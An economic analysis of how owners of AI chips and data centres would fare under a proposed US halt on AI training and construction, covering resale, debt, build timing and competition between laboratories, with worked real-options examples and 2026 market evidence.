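The last column of the table shows that the owner should hold through a longer halt as the resale price drops, because a sale brings in less and the gain from still owning the cluster at resumption is larger. At a resale value of 26, the owner in the worked case holds unless it expects the halt to last more than three and a half years. Ramey and Shapiro similarly conclude from aerospace resale prices that keeping equipment has a high option value because it sells for so little, and that a firm may be right to hold on for a long time in case production recovers. One of the plants they studied had run at very low levels for almost a decade during an earlier slump and sold none of its equipment.

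Lower rents would not change the earlier result for an owner who can rent out its chips as profitably as any buyer, because the owner's earnings and the resale price would fall together.

The argument against selling applies after the price has dropped. An owner who can still sell at 50, but expects the price to fall to 26 within weeks, risks losing the chance to sell well by waiting. If it keeps the cluster now, it will probably keep it until the halt ends, which is worth more than 50 only if the halt is expected to last less than about 17 months. The threshold would be 19 months if the price followed its usual path.

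An owner who expects a two-year halt should therefore sell on the first day if it can get 50, but hold if the price has already fallen to 26. This gives owners a reason to rush, but they may not get 50, because buyers can also predict a glut and few would pay that much for capacity they expected to cost 26 a month later. A firm that sold before a bill passed would have a better chance of selling before the price fell, at the risk that no halt ever came.

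### Who could still buy

The large cloud companies are the obvious buyers for chips that will serve customers, because they have data centres, sales staff and income from other businesses. But they have also promised to buy very large numbers of new chips, and any used chips they bought would compete with those. They would probably pay for what a chip could earn from inference and little for its ability to train.

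Investors willing to store chips until the halt ended could pay more. In the aerospace sales, machinery dealers bought 23% of the equipment, and Ramey and Shapiro wondered how much of it the dealers were holding for speculation. Suppose a speculator had the same holding costs as the owner and could resell the cluster for 80 on the day training resumed. It could pay up to 47 today if it expected the halt to last a year, but only 20 if it expected two and a half years. A price as low as 26 would therefore mean either that the market expected a long halt or that few people with money were willing to wait.

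Governments might want chips for public research or defence, or to keep idle computing power under their control. S. 4214 contains no money for this and no provision for buying equipment from owners who can't use it.

Foreign developers in countries without a halt would be the most valuable buyers, because they would be the only specialist buyers still able to put the chips to their best use, training models. Selling to them would also defeat much of the purpose of the halt. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to ban exports of computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands of Congress, if the hardware is for use in an AI data centre or for training or deploying AI models at scale. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country, so an American firm could not get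 around it by selling a cluster it already had abroad. The bill defines hardware to include chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage.

The comparison is demanding because it covers everything on the bill's list, from approval of AI products to union jobs at data centres. Probably no country has all of these laws today, and the United States certainly does not. The bill leaves it to the Secretary or the courts to decide how closely a foreign law would have to match. Under a strict reading, section 4 closes the export market almost completely.

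The export market could also stay closed after building resumed. The law that ended the moratorium would have to end the construction ban, but the export controls are in a separate section with no end date. Unless Congress repealed them too, an owner who held its chips through the halt would still be unable to sell them to most foreign buyers.

Domestic buyers would also have a problem, because the bill freezes upgrades to existing AI data centres and might stop a cloud company from installing chips it bought from a rival. On a plain reading of the bill, buying a complete site as it stood would be neither construction nor upgrading, so whole data centres should be easier to sell than the chips inside them.

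The export clause would do the most damage if combined with a training ban like the one in the superintelligence bill. Owners would then want to sell their training clusters, but foreign buyers would be shut out and domestic buyers would have nowhere to put the clusters.

### How a loan shortens the wait

A loan barely changes the holding rule, because the discount rate already includes the cost of interest. In the worked case, raising that rate from 12% to 15% shortens the longest expected halt that justifies holding from 19 months to about 18. The loan matters because it limits how long the owner can keep paying.

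Suppose the owner of the cluster has borrowed 35 against its resale value of 50. In a chip-backed loan, the chips are the security, and the lender may also have a claim on the rental income from them. The agreement contains covenants, which are conditions that, if the borrower breaks them, let the lender demand early repayment or take over the chips. A common covenant limits the loan to a share of the security's value, here 70%.

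If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, the borrower has to repay about 9 in the first year to keep the loan at 70% of their value. Including interest and upkeep, it needs about 23 in cash, compared with 10 for an owner without debt. If the resale value then fell suddenly from 50 to 26, the borrower would need about another 16 at once, in the same month as other owners with similar loans.

An owner without debt who expects the halt to last a year should hold, because the cluster is worth 61.5 to it and a sale brings 50. The next table gives the value of holding for the same owner with debt, if a lender will force a sale should the halt continue past a certain time. In the last column, other lenders are forcing sales too, which lowers the price by 47%.

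| Lender forces a sale after | Value of holding, normal resale price | Value of holding, price 47% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| 6 months | 56.6 | 45.0 |
| 12 months | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| 18 months | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Never | 61.5 | 61.5 |

*Present values in millions of dollars. Illustrative calculation with λ = 1 and the other numbers as in the worked case.*

At the normal resale price, even an owner with three months of funding left should hold and take the chance that the halt ends first. If running out would force it to sell in a slump, an owner with less than about nine months of funding should sell immediately, even though it expects to need only a year's worth. Each owner that sells for this reason deepens the slump and makes it rational for the next one to sell.

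Rental income protects a borrower better than the value of its chips does. If the cluster's 2,800 or so chips stayed rented out after a 29% fall in rents, they would still bring in about $36 million a year, more than the $23 million it needs. Many lenders look to that income first. The economists Kermani and Ma find that covenants, and the control they give lenders, allow firms to borrow far more than their assets would fetch in a liquidation. A firm that has borrowed against its rental income could survive a fall in chip prices, but it would be in danger if its main customer was a laboratory that rented chips only for training and stopped.

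### The October 2026 sell-off

The companies with the most chip debt had trouble borrowing well before any halt. In mid-October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, fell by almost 25% in a week, and one of its unsecured bonds fell to a distressed price, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), citing Financial Times reporting. A $1.1 billion bond tied to a data-centre site in Virginia, leased to CoreWeave, lost about 5% within three weeks of its sale. The second bond presumably held up better partly because a building backs it.

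*AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on several newspapers, adds that the unsecured bond was yielding more than 15%. Citing the New York Times, it reports that CoreWeave had $72 billion in liabilities for running 51 data centres, and that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the falls irrational. The shares recovered somewhat after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended the company, though Nvidia sells it chips and has an interest in its survival.

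CoreWeave's leases on its data centres run for 15 years or more, while customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI rent its capacity for shorter periods. Normally the risk is that customers will renew at lower rents. A halt could bring that risk forward for every customer who rented for training, while CoreWeave's own leases would continue.

New loans were also getting scarcer. Worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Monthly totals vary a lot, so the 80% drop may overstate the change, but a neocloud that needed to refinance that autumn had far fewer lenders to ask. A halt would give lenders a further reason to refuse.

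The large cloud companies are better placed than neoclouds. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) reports that analysts at Gartner, a research firm, think neoclouds are the most exposed to weak returns on AI spending because the largest clouds have more varied income. The analysts predict that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly distinguishes clouds with strong balance sheets from data-centre developers who face power shortages and don't know how long their equipment will stay useful. Size doesn't fully protect a company, though, as Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, lost 9% of its share value in the same sell-off.

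During a halt, a cloud company with cash could take as long to sell as the owner of the first aerospace plant did, and could buy from others when prices were lowest, while a neocloud might have to accept the first offer.

### What lenders would want

A lender owed 35 can get all its money back today if the chips would sell for 50. Waiting exposes it to a fall in the resale price with nothing to gain, because it would still receive only 35 if the halt ended and the cluster were worth 100. So lenders have most reason to force a sale early in a halt, when the option to wait is still worth a lot to the owner.

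Once the resale value has dropped to 26, a sale no longer covers the loan. If the lender froze the interest and let the borrower keep the cluster, it could expect about 31 in present value, provided the borrower kept paying for upkeep. If it seized the chips and paid for upkeep itself, waiting would be worth only about 22, so it would do better to sell for 26. A borrower who can still afford the upkeep can therefore bargain for easier terms in return for maintaining the chips, and it will keep any value above 35 when training resumes. American Airlines was in a comparable position after it bought TWA in 2001, and it substantially reduced the lease payments on TWA's aircraft.

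This kind of bargain is easier to reach with one bank than with hundreds of bondholders, and the borrower must have some cash left. A neocloud that spent its last reserves on repayments in the first months of the halt would have nothing to offer by the time its lenders were ready to wait.

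## Whether to keep building during a halt

An owner can use a finished cluster to serve customers or sell it, but can do neither with a half-built data centre until someone pays to complete it. S. 4214 would stop all such construction, so the owner would have no decision to make. The owner does have a choice if a halt covers only training, as in the superintelligence bill, or if the site is in a country without a construction ban.

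### The option to delay

A firm with a site and a plan can build now or later. Once it has built, it cannot get the money back, so building uses up the option to wait. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how much a project should be worth before a firm gives up that option. If the project costs K and its value V fluctuates at random, the firm should build when V reaches

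V\* = K × β/(β − 1).

Here β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = r, where σ is the volatility of the project's value and α is its expected growth rate.

A higher V\* gives the firm a larger gain but a longer wait. A dollar received when the project's value first reaches V\* is worth (V/V\*)^β today, so the option is worth (V\* − K) × (V/V\*)^β if the firm waits for V\*. The formula gives the V\* that maximizes this value.

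With a 12% discount rate, 20% volatility and no growth, β is 3, as it was for the idle plant, and the factor is 1.5, so a data centre that costs 100 should be worth 150 before the firm builds it. If it is worth 100 today, building it now gains nothing. The option to build has a present value of 7.5 if the firm waits until the data centre is worth 110, 14.8 if it waits for 150, and 12.5 if it waits for 200. A firm that built at 130 instead of 150 would lose only about 8% of the option's value, so the threshold only needs to be roughly right.

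In McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper, the factor is 2 when the discount rate is 2%, volatility is about 14% and the project's value has no trend. It falls to 1.56 at a discount rate of 5%. If the project's value is expected to fall by 25% a year, the factor is only 1.04, because there is little point in waiting.

The paper also covers an opportunity that could disappear suddenly. A constant yearly chance of losing it has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. If a firm had a 20% chance each year of losing its site or its place in the queue for a grid connection, the factor would fall from 1.5 to about 1.28. The risk of being pre-empted by a rival has a similar effect.

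### Why only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm watches a value that moves a little every day, whereas during a halt large news arrives occasionally. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) studies investors who weigh the extra return from committing early against the information they gain by waiting. His 1980 working paper states that an investor should invest if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

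Suppose a data centre costs 70, and the firm will learn next year whether it is worth 100 or 40, with a 20% chance of the lower figure. Ignoring interest, building now brings an expected gain of 18. The expected loss from the bad outcome is 20% of 30, or 6, so the firm should still wait if a year's delay costs less than 6. If the good outcome were worth 200 instead of 100, the expected gain would rise to 98, but the expected loss from the bad outcome would still be 6. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, calls Bernanke's result the "Bad News Principle".

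Good news affects the decision to keep building indirectly, if it raises the cost of delay. A firm that expects large profits loses more by opening late, but only if it could have opened in time to earn them. During a halt, whether it could have done so depends on how long construction takes.

Bernanke's example resembles an open-ended halt. Oil exporters unexpectedly form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can build energy-intensive plants, which do very well if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving plants, which do moderately well either way. They may stop building altogether, even though both kinds of plant always earn something and idle money earns nothing. The longer the cartel lasts, the more likely they think it is to be permanent. They keep building energy-intensive plants at first, then pause, and finally put all their accumulated money into energy-saving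 plants.

An AI firm might face a similar choice between a remote campus designed for training and a site near customers that suits inference. Suppose the campus earns 10 a year if training is legal and 6 if it isn't, while the site near customers earns 8 either way. The halt has an even chance of ending in a year, and otherwise it becomes permanent. If the firm values next year's income at 90% of this year's, the campus is worth 78 and the site near customers 80, but waiting a year and then choosing between them is worth 81. The firm should wait, even though either project would earn money from the first day.

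Waiting helps only if the firm will learn something soon. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink in the near future does not affect the decision to invest, so a halt with no visible steps towards its end gives a firm less reason to delay building.

A resale market does not remove the problem either. An individual firm can sell a building it regrets, but Bernanke points out that someone still has to own it, and the price will reflect that.

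### What oil and gas drillers did

Oil drilling is a good test of these models because it is irreversible and because oil option prices show how volatile traders expect the oil price to be. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared drilling in Texas with a model of the best response to that expected volatility. The size of firms' response matched the theory. Kellogg also found that firms would lose an economically significant amount by ignoring changes in volatility. Volatility taken from option prices explained firms' drilling better than measures based on past prices.

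This is stronger support than the evidence from gold mines, where volatility had only a modest effect on closures. A later study of natural gas wells, *Real Option Exercise*, also finds that firms respond to volatility, but that they systematically drill too early and lose substantial option value. The two results are compatible, since a firm can react correctly to a change in volatility and still set its threshold too low. If AI firms behave like gas drillers, they will build sooner during a halt than they should under the rules here.

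Drillers can look up the market's estimate of volatility, but the owner of a data-centre site has no options market for the end date of a halt. A well also takes much less time to finish than a data centre, so drillers lose less by waiting for good news.

### How building time changes the decision

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that an American data centre takes an average of 24 months to go from project approval to running chips. A firm that starts only when the halt ends would therefore wait, on average, another two years for the new capacity.

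Economists disagree about whether building time makes uncertain investors more or less cautious. Majd and Pindyck (1987) modelled a firm that can spend only a limited amount each year on a project and can stop at any stage, and found that building time makes uncertainty a stronger reason to wait. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found that it can have the opposite effect, because a firm that waits for high prices may miss them while it builds, and a firm that has started can still abandon the project if prices fall.

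*Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* modifies Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it can be solved exactly. In the modified model, uncertainty discourages investment if construction is quick enough, but if construction is slow enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and greater uncertainty discourages it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that with plausible numbers uncertainty brings investment forward slightly but makes the plant smaller.

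These models deal with fluctuating prices, but the effect of building time is easier to see in a halt. Suppose a firm pays 70 at the start to build a data centre, which takes two years to build and would be worth 100 on the day it opened. It can't open until the halt is over. At a 12% discount rate, 100 in two years is worth 78.7 today, so without a halt the project would gain 8.7.

Delaying the start by a month saves a month's interest on 70, whatever happens. It also costs a month's return on 78.7, but only if the halt ends within two years, because otherwise the building would have stood finished and closed. The firm should therefore start now if the chance that the halt ends within the building time is greater than

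70/78.7 = 89%.

If the halt ends at a constant rate λ, the chance reaches 89% when λ is about 1.1 per year, an expected halt of about 11 months.

Suppose the firm is halfway through, with 35 already spent, 35 still to pay and a year of work left. The first 35 is a sunk cost. The finished building is worth 88.7 today, so the firm should continue if the chance that the halt ends within a year is above 35/88.7, or 39%. This condition is met if the expected halt is no longer than two years.

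| Case | New project: start if the expected halt is under | Half-built: continue if the expected halt is under |
|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 11 months | 24 months |
| Upkeep of 3 a year if finished and closed | 10 months | 17 months |
| Earnings of 4 a year if open during the halt | 13 months | about 10 years |
| Worth 90 on opening instead of 100 | 5 months | 21 months |
| Total cost of 60 instead of 70 | 17 months | 29 months |

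*Illustrative calculation. Each row changes one number in the worked case. Half of the total cost remains to be paid in the last column.*

The half-built project can withstand a much longer halt in every row. The table leaves out the cost of interrupting the work. If it costs 5 to secure the site, pay off contractors and rehire them later, the firm in the worked case should finish the building unless it expects the halt to last more than about four years.

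The third row matters most under a halt on training alone, because a data centre could open during the halt and serve customers. A half-built site that would earn 4 a year during the halt, a third of its normal income, is nearly always worth finishing. A new project would need to earn about 10.7 a year from inference, or 89% of normal, to be worth starting however long the halt lasted.

Not knowing the end date makes the firm less willing to start a new project but more willing to continue a half-built one. With a known date, the firm would time the work so that the building opened on that day. It would start a new project at once if the halt had less than 24 months to run, and continue a half-built one if it had less than 12. When the date is unknown, the limit for the new project falls to 11 months, while the limit for the half-built one rises to 24. The difference comes from the remaining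 cost. Interest on 35 is small compared with what the firm would lose by being late, but interest on 70 is nearly as much as that loss.

The constant ending rate also means that a firm that decides against starting today will make the same decision every day until the halt ends. Every firm that made this choice would start on the same day and compete for the same builders and electrical equipment. Two years would then be an optimistic estimate of building time.

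### Buildings early, chips late

The worked case treats the whole cost as one payment, but the firm can pay for the building and the chips at different times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that chips and other computing equipment account for the large majority of a data centre's capital cost and typically arrive at the end of construction. A firm can therefore start on the building, which is slower and cheaper, and leave the chips until it knows more about the halt.

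Suppose the land, building and power connection cost 20 of the 70 at the start, and the chips cost the other 50 on the day the site opens. The firm then risks 20 to have a site ready that is worth 50 after paying for the chips. It should start if it expects the halt to last less than about 34 months, compared with 11 months when it has to pay for everything at the start. If the chips take six months to arrive, the limit falls to about 25 months.

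The rule for ordering chips is much stricter if the halt leaves them unusable. Suppose a batch costs 80, takes six months to arrive, and is worth 100 if it can start training immediately. In a warehouse it loses 30% of its value a year, while a firm that orders later gets newer chips for the same money. The firm should order during the halt only if it expects the halt to end within about two months. That limit rises to only a little over three months if delivery takes a year, and to about four months if it takes 18 months.

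If customers will rent chips for inference during the halt, the firm can order them as it would at any other time, using the inference income in place of the training income.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that firms may lose the freedom to order chips late. As operators sign longer contracts with chip designers or make their own chips, delivery dates may become fixed well in advance, and chips could end up in warehouses if a site has no power. A halt that kept a site closed would have the same effect.

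The report also models the cost of delaying a data centre that could otherwise be serving customers, using a 100-megawatt American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A three-month delay costs $178 million, a six-month delay $353 million and a one-year delay $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. The one-year delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price would. At current prices, the site would take in nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity.

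Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their conclusions as tentative. Their estimates use public data and depend on the rents chips can earn today. If many training chips moved to inference and rents fell, each month of delay would cost less and firms would have less reason to hurry.

### What cancellation terms do

Many firms would have chips on order when a halt began and would have to choose between taking delivery and cancelling. Their contracts would strongly influence that choice.

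This example uses the same batch of chips, due for delivery today at a price of 80, and assumes the firm can neither use nor sell them during the halt. The firm can buy and store them, or pay a fee to cancel and reorder when the halt ends. The table gives the fee at which the two choices are equally good. Above that fee, the firm should take the chips.

| Expected remaining duration of the halt | Highest cancellation fee worth paying |
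|---|---|
| 6 months | 13% of the price |
| 1 year | 28% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 4 years | 65% |

*Illustrative calculation with no storage costs and six months' delivery for a new order.*

A deposit the firm would lose by cancelling works like a cancellation fee. With a 25% fee, a firm would store the chips if it expected a six-month halt and cancel the order if it expected a year-long one. If the contract gave no right to cancel, nearly all the chips would go into warehouses, adding to the computing power ready for use when the halt ends.

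The cancellation terms on existing chip orders determine who bears the loss. If customers can cancel cheaply, the chip maker is left with unsold stock or unused factory time. If they can't, they pay for chips that lose value in storage, and the chip maker keeps its income until those orders run out. New orders would fall in either case.

A chip maker has less reason to enforce its terms when other customers are waiting for the same chips, because it can resell a cancelled order at little cost. This was the case in 2026, when customers had booked new capacity months ahead. In an industry-wide halt, many customers would cancel at once, and the chip maker would have good reason to hold them to their contracts while the chips' resale value was falling.

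Even without a halt, large customers have reduced their orders. In a July 2025 commentary, *AI helped save the chip industry*, the engineering professor Kumar says that Microsoft had cancelled equipment orders for several data-centre projects and that Meta, Amazon and Google had reportedly cut their orders for AI chips. Less than a year later there was a shortage. A supplier that had cut production because of those reports would have missed the recovery, so a few months of weak orders may be a poor guide to long-term demand.

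Suppliers also have an option to delay. Kumar puts the cost of a new chip plant at tens of billions of dollars and notes that few customers outside AI want to pay for the advanced technology in AI processors. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, could therefore lose a lot by expanding just before demand disappears. During a halt it would probably finish its nearly completed plants and postpone the rest, for the same reasons as a data-centre developer.

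If customers cancelled their chip orders during a halt and factories stopped expanding, chips would be scarcer when training resumed, because those customers would all order again at once. A customer worried about this could pay a supplier to reserve production for it, with the right to cancel, instead of buying chips it can't use. The price of such a reservation would also give the supplier some evidence of real demand.

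### The delayed projects of 2026

Developers were already delaying data centres in 2026 without a national halt. Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year. RegLayer, the regulatory intelligence company that produced the count, calls it conservative because it focused on the largest projects. Analysts at Bernstein, a research firm, thought only about 35% of the planned projects were credible. OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project.

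A firm that pauses a project keeps the option to build, unlike one that withdraws it. The total of 47 combines paused and withdrawn projects with those that authorities blocked, so it can't show how many developers were waiting and how many had given up.

Developers that had already signed customers had less freedom to wait. According to Hindustan Times, some contracts let customers leave if a data centre opens late. Nscale, the London neocloud whose agreement with Anthropic has such a clause, had 25,000 advanced AI chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has not yet completed a data centre and needs $174 billion to fulfil contracts that could bring in $430 billion, mostly from OpenAI.

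If a construction ban delayed such a site past its deadline, the customer might be able to leave, depending on how the contract treated a change in the law. The developer would then have an unfinished building and no tenant, a larger loss than the delay alone.

Delaying delivery can be expensive. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building a site in Texas for Anthropic's use. It changed its lease to get a later delivery date, and agreed to cover the first $359 million of any cost overrun. The changes required about $750 million of extra equity. Cipher made them partly because Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack had altered the design, so the cost of the delay alone is unclear.

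### Local bans

More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other limits on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the same Financial Times research. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that about half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny.

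A local ban gives a developer less reason to wait than a national one, because the developer can build elsewhere. If it moves, it loses the time and money it has spent on the original site and may have to start again in a new queue for power. Land that already has its permits and a grid connection becomes more valuable.

The threat of a ban affects projects before any law passes. In the worked case, the project gains 8.7 if all goes well. If a ban partway through construction would leave the firm with something worth only 40 today, a 22% chance of a ban during the two-year build is enough to wipe out that gain. Few owners in a state debating a pause could dismiss that risk.

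Some bans exempt projects that have already begun, which gives developers a reason to start early. S. 4214 has no such exemption, so a developer that thought the bill might pass would speed up sites it could finish before the ban took effect and postpone the others.

### Regulation or weak revenue?

Share prices fell sharply in the days after the November elections, wiping out about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory, and others said that investors were fleeing a coming crackdown on AI. MacCarthy and Klaus argue instead that AI shares were already falling in October because investors had realised that revenue would not justify the spending. On 14 October Gartner had estimated that through 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

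In the worked case, an unbuilt project is worth 8.7 without a halt and still about 7.0 with a halt that lasts two years on average, because the firm can wait and build later. If the finished data centre were worth 11% less, the project would be worth nothing, even without a halt. Fear of a temporary halt should therefore lead mainly to postponements, while weak revenue should lead to cancellations.

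The timing of the October fall supports MacCarthy and Klaus, although not conclusively, because investors could have expected a Democratic victory and sold before the vote. The November fall came so soon after the results that the election probably contributed to it, and investors already worried about revenue would have been easier to frighten. Regulation and revenue are also connected, since stricter rules on new models could reduce what AI companies earn.

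MacCarthy and Klaus suggest that slower construction could help AI developers. They quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who says that the local backlash against data centres "might save them from themselves". In their hypothetical example, companies plan 1,000 data centres when the industry can support only 100, and local opposition prevents much of the excess.

That view is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie model, in which a year's delay costs a single site more than $500 million. That figure starts from today's prices, at a time when customers want more computing power than they can get, but MacCarthy and Klaus think demand will fall short of expectations. If they are right, delay would cost builders much less and might even save them money.

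A ban on construction should raise the value of data centres already running, while weak demand should lower it. Data-centre rents and the share prices of companies with finished sites would therefore be better evidence than the market as a whole. CoreWeave, which had 51 data centres in operation, saw its shares recover in the second week of November, as we would expect if investors feared a construction ban. But CoreWeave also reported earnings that week and still had sites to finish, so the recovery can't settle the dispute.

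## How rivals change the decision

The holding rule took the resumption value, R, as given, but R depends on how many rivals are ready to train, and those rivals are also deciding whether to wait. Economists have studied how this competition affects the option to wait, mostly for firms deciding when to build.

### When thousands of firms could build

In the earlier example of McDonald and Siegel's formula, a firm without rivals should build a plant that costs 100 only once it is worth 150. At a 12% discount rate, the plant reaches that value when it earns 18 a year.

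If thousands of firms could build the same plant, new entrants would push income back down each time it reached a certain level. Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that the lone firm's strategy may still be the best one in a competitive industry, even though a firm might seem to have less reason to wait when others would take its place. In the example, entry caps income at 18, and a plant earning 18 under that cap is worth only the 100 it cost.

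A firm that ignored future entry would think it was gaining 50 by building and giving up an option worth 50. Both figures are really zero, so the two errors cancel out and the firm builds at the right time. A neocloud adding a few thousand chips to a market of millions is in roughly this position. It can decide when to build without forecasting its rivals' entry, but it would mislead its lenders if it valued the data centre at 150.

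### When there are only a few

That result doesn't apply to frontier laboratories because they are too large and too few. In 2002 Steven Grenadier, an economist at Stanford, modelled an industry with any number of firms, each of which considers how its own new capacity affects the price. The table applies his approach to the same plant, assuming that a 1% fall in price raises demand by 2%.

| Number of firms | Yearly income per plant at which firms add more | Value of a new plant | Gain over its cost |
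|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 24 | 133 | 33 |
| 5 | 20 | 111 | 11 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 105 | 5 |
| Thousands | 18 | 100 | 0 |

*Illustrative calculation. Each plant costs 100, and its value allows for later additions by all firms.*

A monopolist waits to build until income reaches 36, because each new plant lowers the price its existing plants earn. With one competitor, the gain from waiting falls by two-thirds, and with ten firms it almost disappears. Firms still wait for an income well above the 12 that would cover interest on the plant.

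The calculation assumes that firms don't respond to one another's additions. If they do, even two firms may compete the whole gain away.

### Racing to be first

In these models an early plant and a late one earn the same, but pre-emption models reward the firm that moves first. Suppose two firms can each build one data centre for 100. The first earns all the market's income until the second opens, and then they share it equally. The second firm would wait until total income reached 36, so that its half was 18.

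A firm certain to go first would build when income reached 18. If neither firm is certain, each has a reason to build slightly before the other, so the first investment comes earlier, at the point where going first is worth no more than going second. In the example, that happens when income is about 13.2. The opportunity is then worth about 2.5 to each firm, compared with 12.3 to a firm certain to go first.

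Going second can also have advantages, such as learning from the pioneer's mistakes. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* notes that in the standard two-firm models, firms invest earlier than is best for society. When the paper adds a second-mover advantage, firms wait significantly longer to invest. AI developers may have reasons both to invest early and to wait, because a leader can win customers while followers copy its methods.

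During a halt, the law sets the date when training can resume, so laboratories can compete only to be ready by then. A laboratory that holds its chips, staff and power contracts might start months before one that has to rebuild them. Some of its gain would be business taken from that rival, which adds nothing to the industry's total, so holding is worth more to each laboratory than to the industry.

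### Two laboratories choose whether to hold

Suppose two laboratories each own a cluster like the one in the worked case, which would sell for 50. They expect the halt to last a year, and each decides once, on the first day.

If only one of the two laboratories holds, it leads for six months after training resumes, and its cluster is worth 100 on the day the halt ends. If both hold, neither leads, and each cluster is worth 75. A laboratory that sells while its rival holds receives 50 but later loses existing customers, which costs it 15 in present value.

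| | Rival holds | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory holds | 43.9 | 61.5 |
| This laboratory sells | 35 | 50 |

*Payoff to one laboratory, in millions of dollars at present value. The rival faces the same choices. Illustrative calculation.*

Holding pays better whatever the rival does, so both hold and get 43.9 each, although they would get 50 each if both sold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. With these payoffs, it arises if the laboratories expect the halt to last between about nine and 17 months. If they expect a shorter halt, both are right to hold, and if they expect a longer one, both sell.

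The gain from selling together also depends on the price. If two large sales pushed the price below about 44, the laboratories would do better to hold.

Now suppose starting first brings no lead. A cluster is worth 75 when training resumes, whether or not the rival held, and a laboratory that sells loses no customers. Holding is worth 43.9 and selling is worth 50, so both laboratories sell.

The outcome therefore depends on how long the lead would last. If the leader's gain and the other laboratory's loss are proportional to the length of the lead, both laboratories hold their capacity when the lead would last more than about two and a half months, and both sell when it would last less than about two. Between those lengths, one holds and the other sells.

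A lead could also hurt the laboratory left behind more than it helped the leader. Suppose a cluster would be worth only 80 to a lone holder, while a laboratory that sold would still lose 15 if its rival held. Each laboratory would then do whatever it expected the other to do, and both could end up holding idle clusters only because neither trusted the other to sell.

### How long a lead lasts

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models, for about a year. The lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. With a lead that short, both laboratories in the example would sell.

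But those figures track models, and a laboratory can replace its own model at the top, so a firm may stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held the first two places in the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, with Meta third. In the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expects other developers to find it hard to catch up with the top two. But the gap between the leaders is small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

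Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, give a second measure.

| Comparison | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

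*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly from three months in an October 2025 estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and found the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI.

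A lead of three or four months would make both laboratories in the example hold, so the evidence falls on both sides of the crossing point. The evidence also comes from developers that kept their chips throughout. A laboratory that had sold its cluster would first have to find another, and could fall much further behind if chips took six months to arrive. It might hardly fall behind if cloud companies had spare chips to rent on the first day.

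A lead might last longer if AI systems did more of the work of improving AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI's growing role in this work is the main reason progress has been drastically faster since about the summer. OpenAI's measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) are more mixed. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But they succeeded only 35% of the time at launching training runs, and OpenAI says that humans remain a core part of the research. These figures don't yet show a lead that extends itself, but that could change by the end of a long halt.

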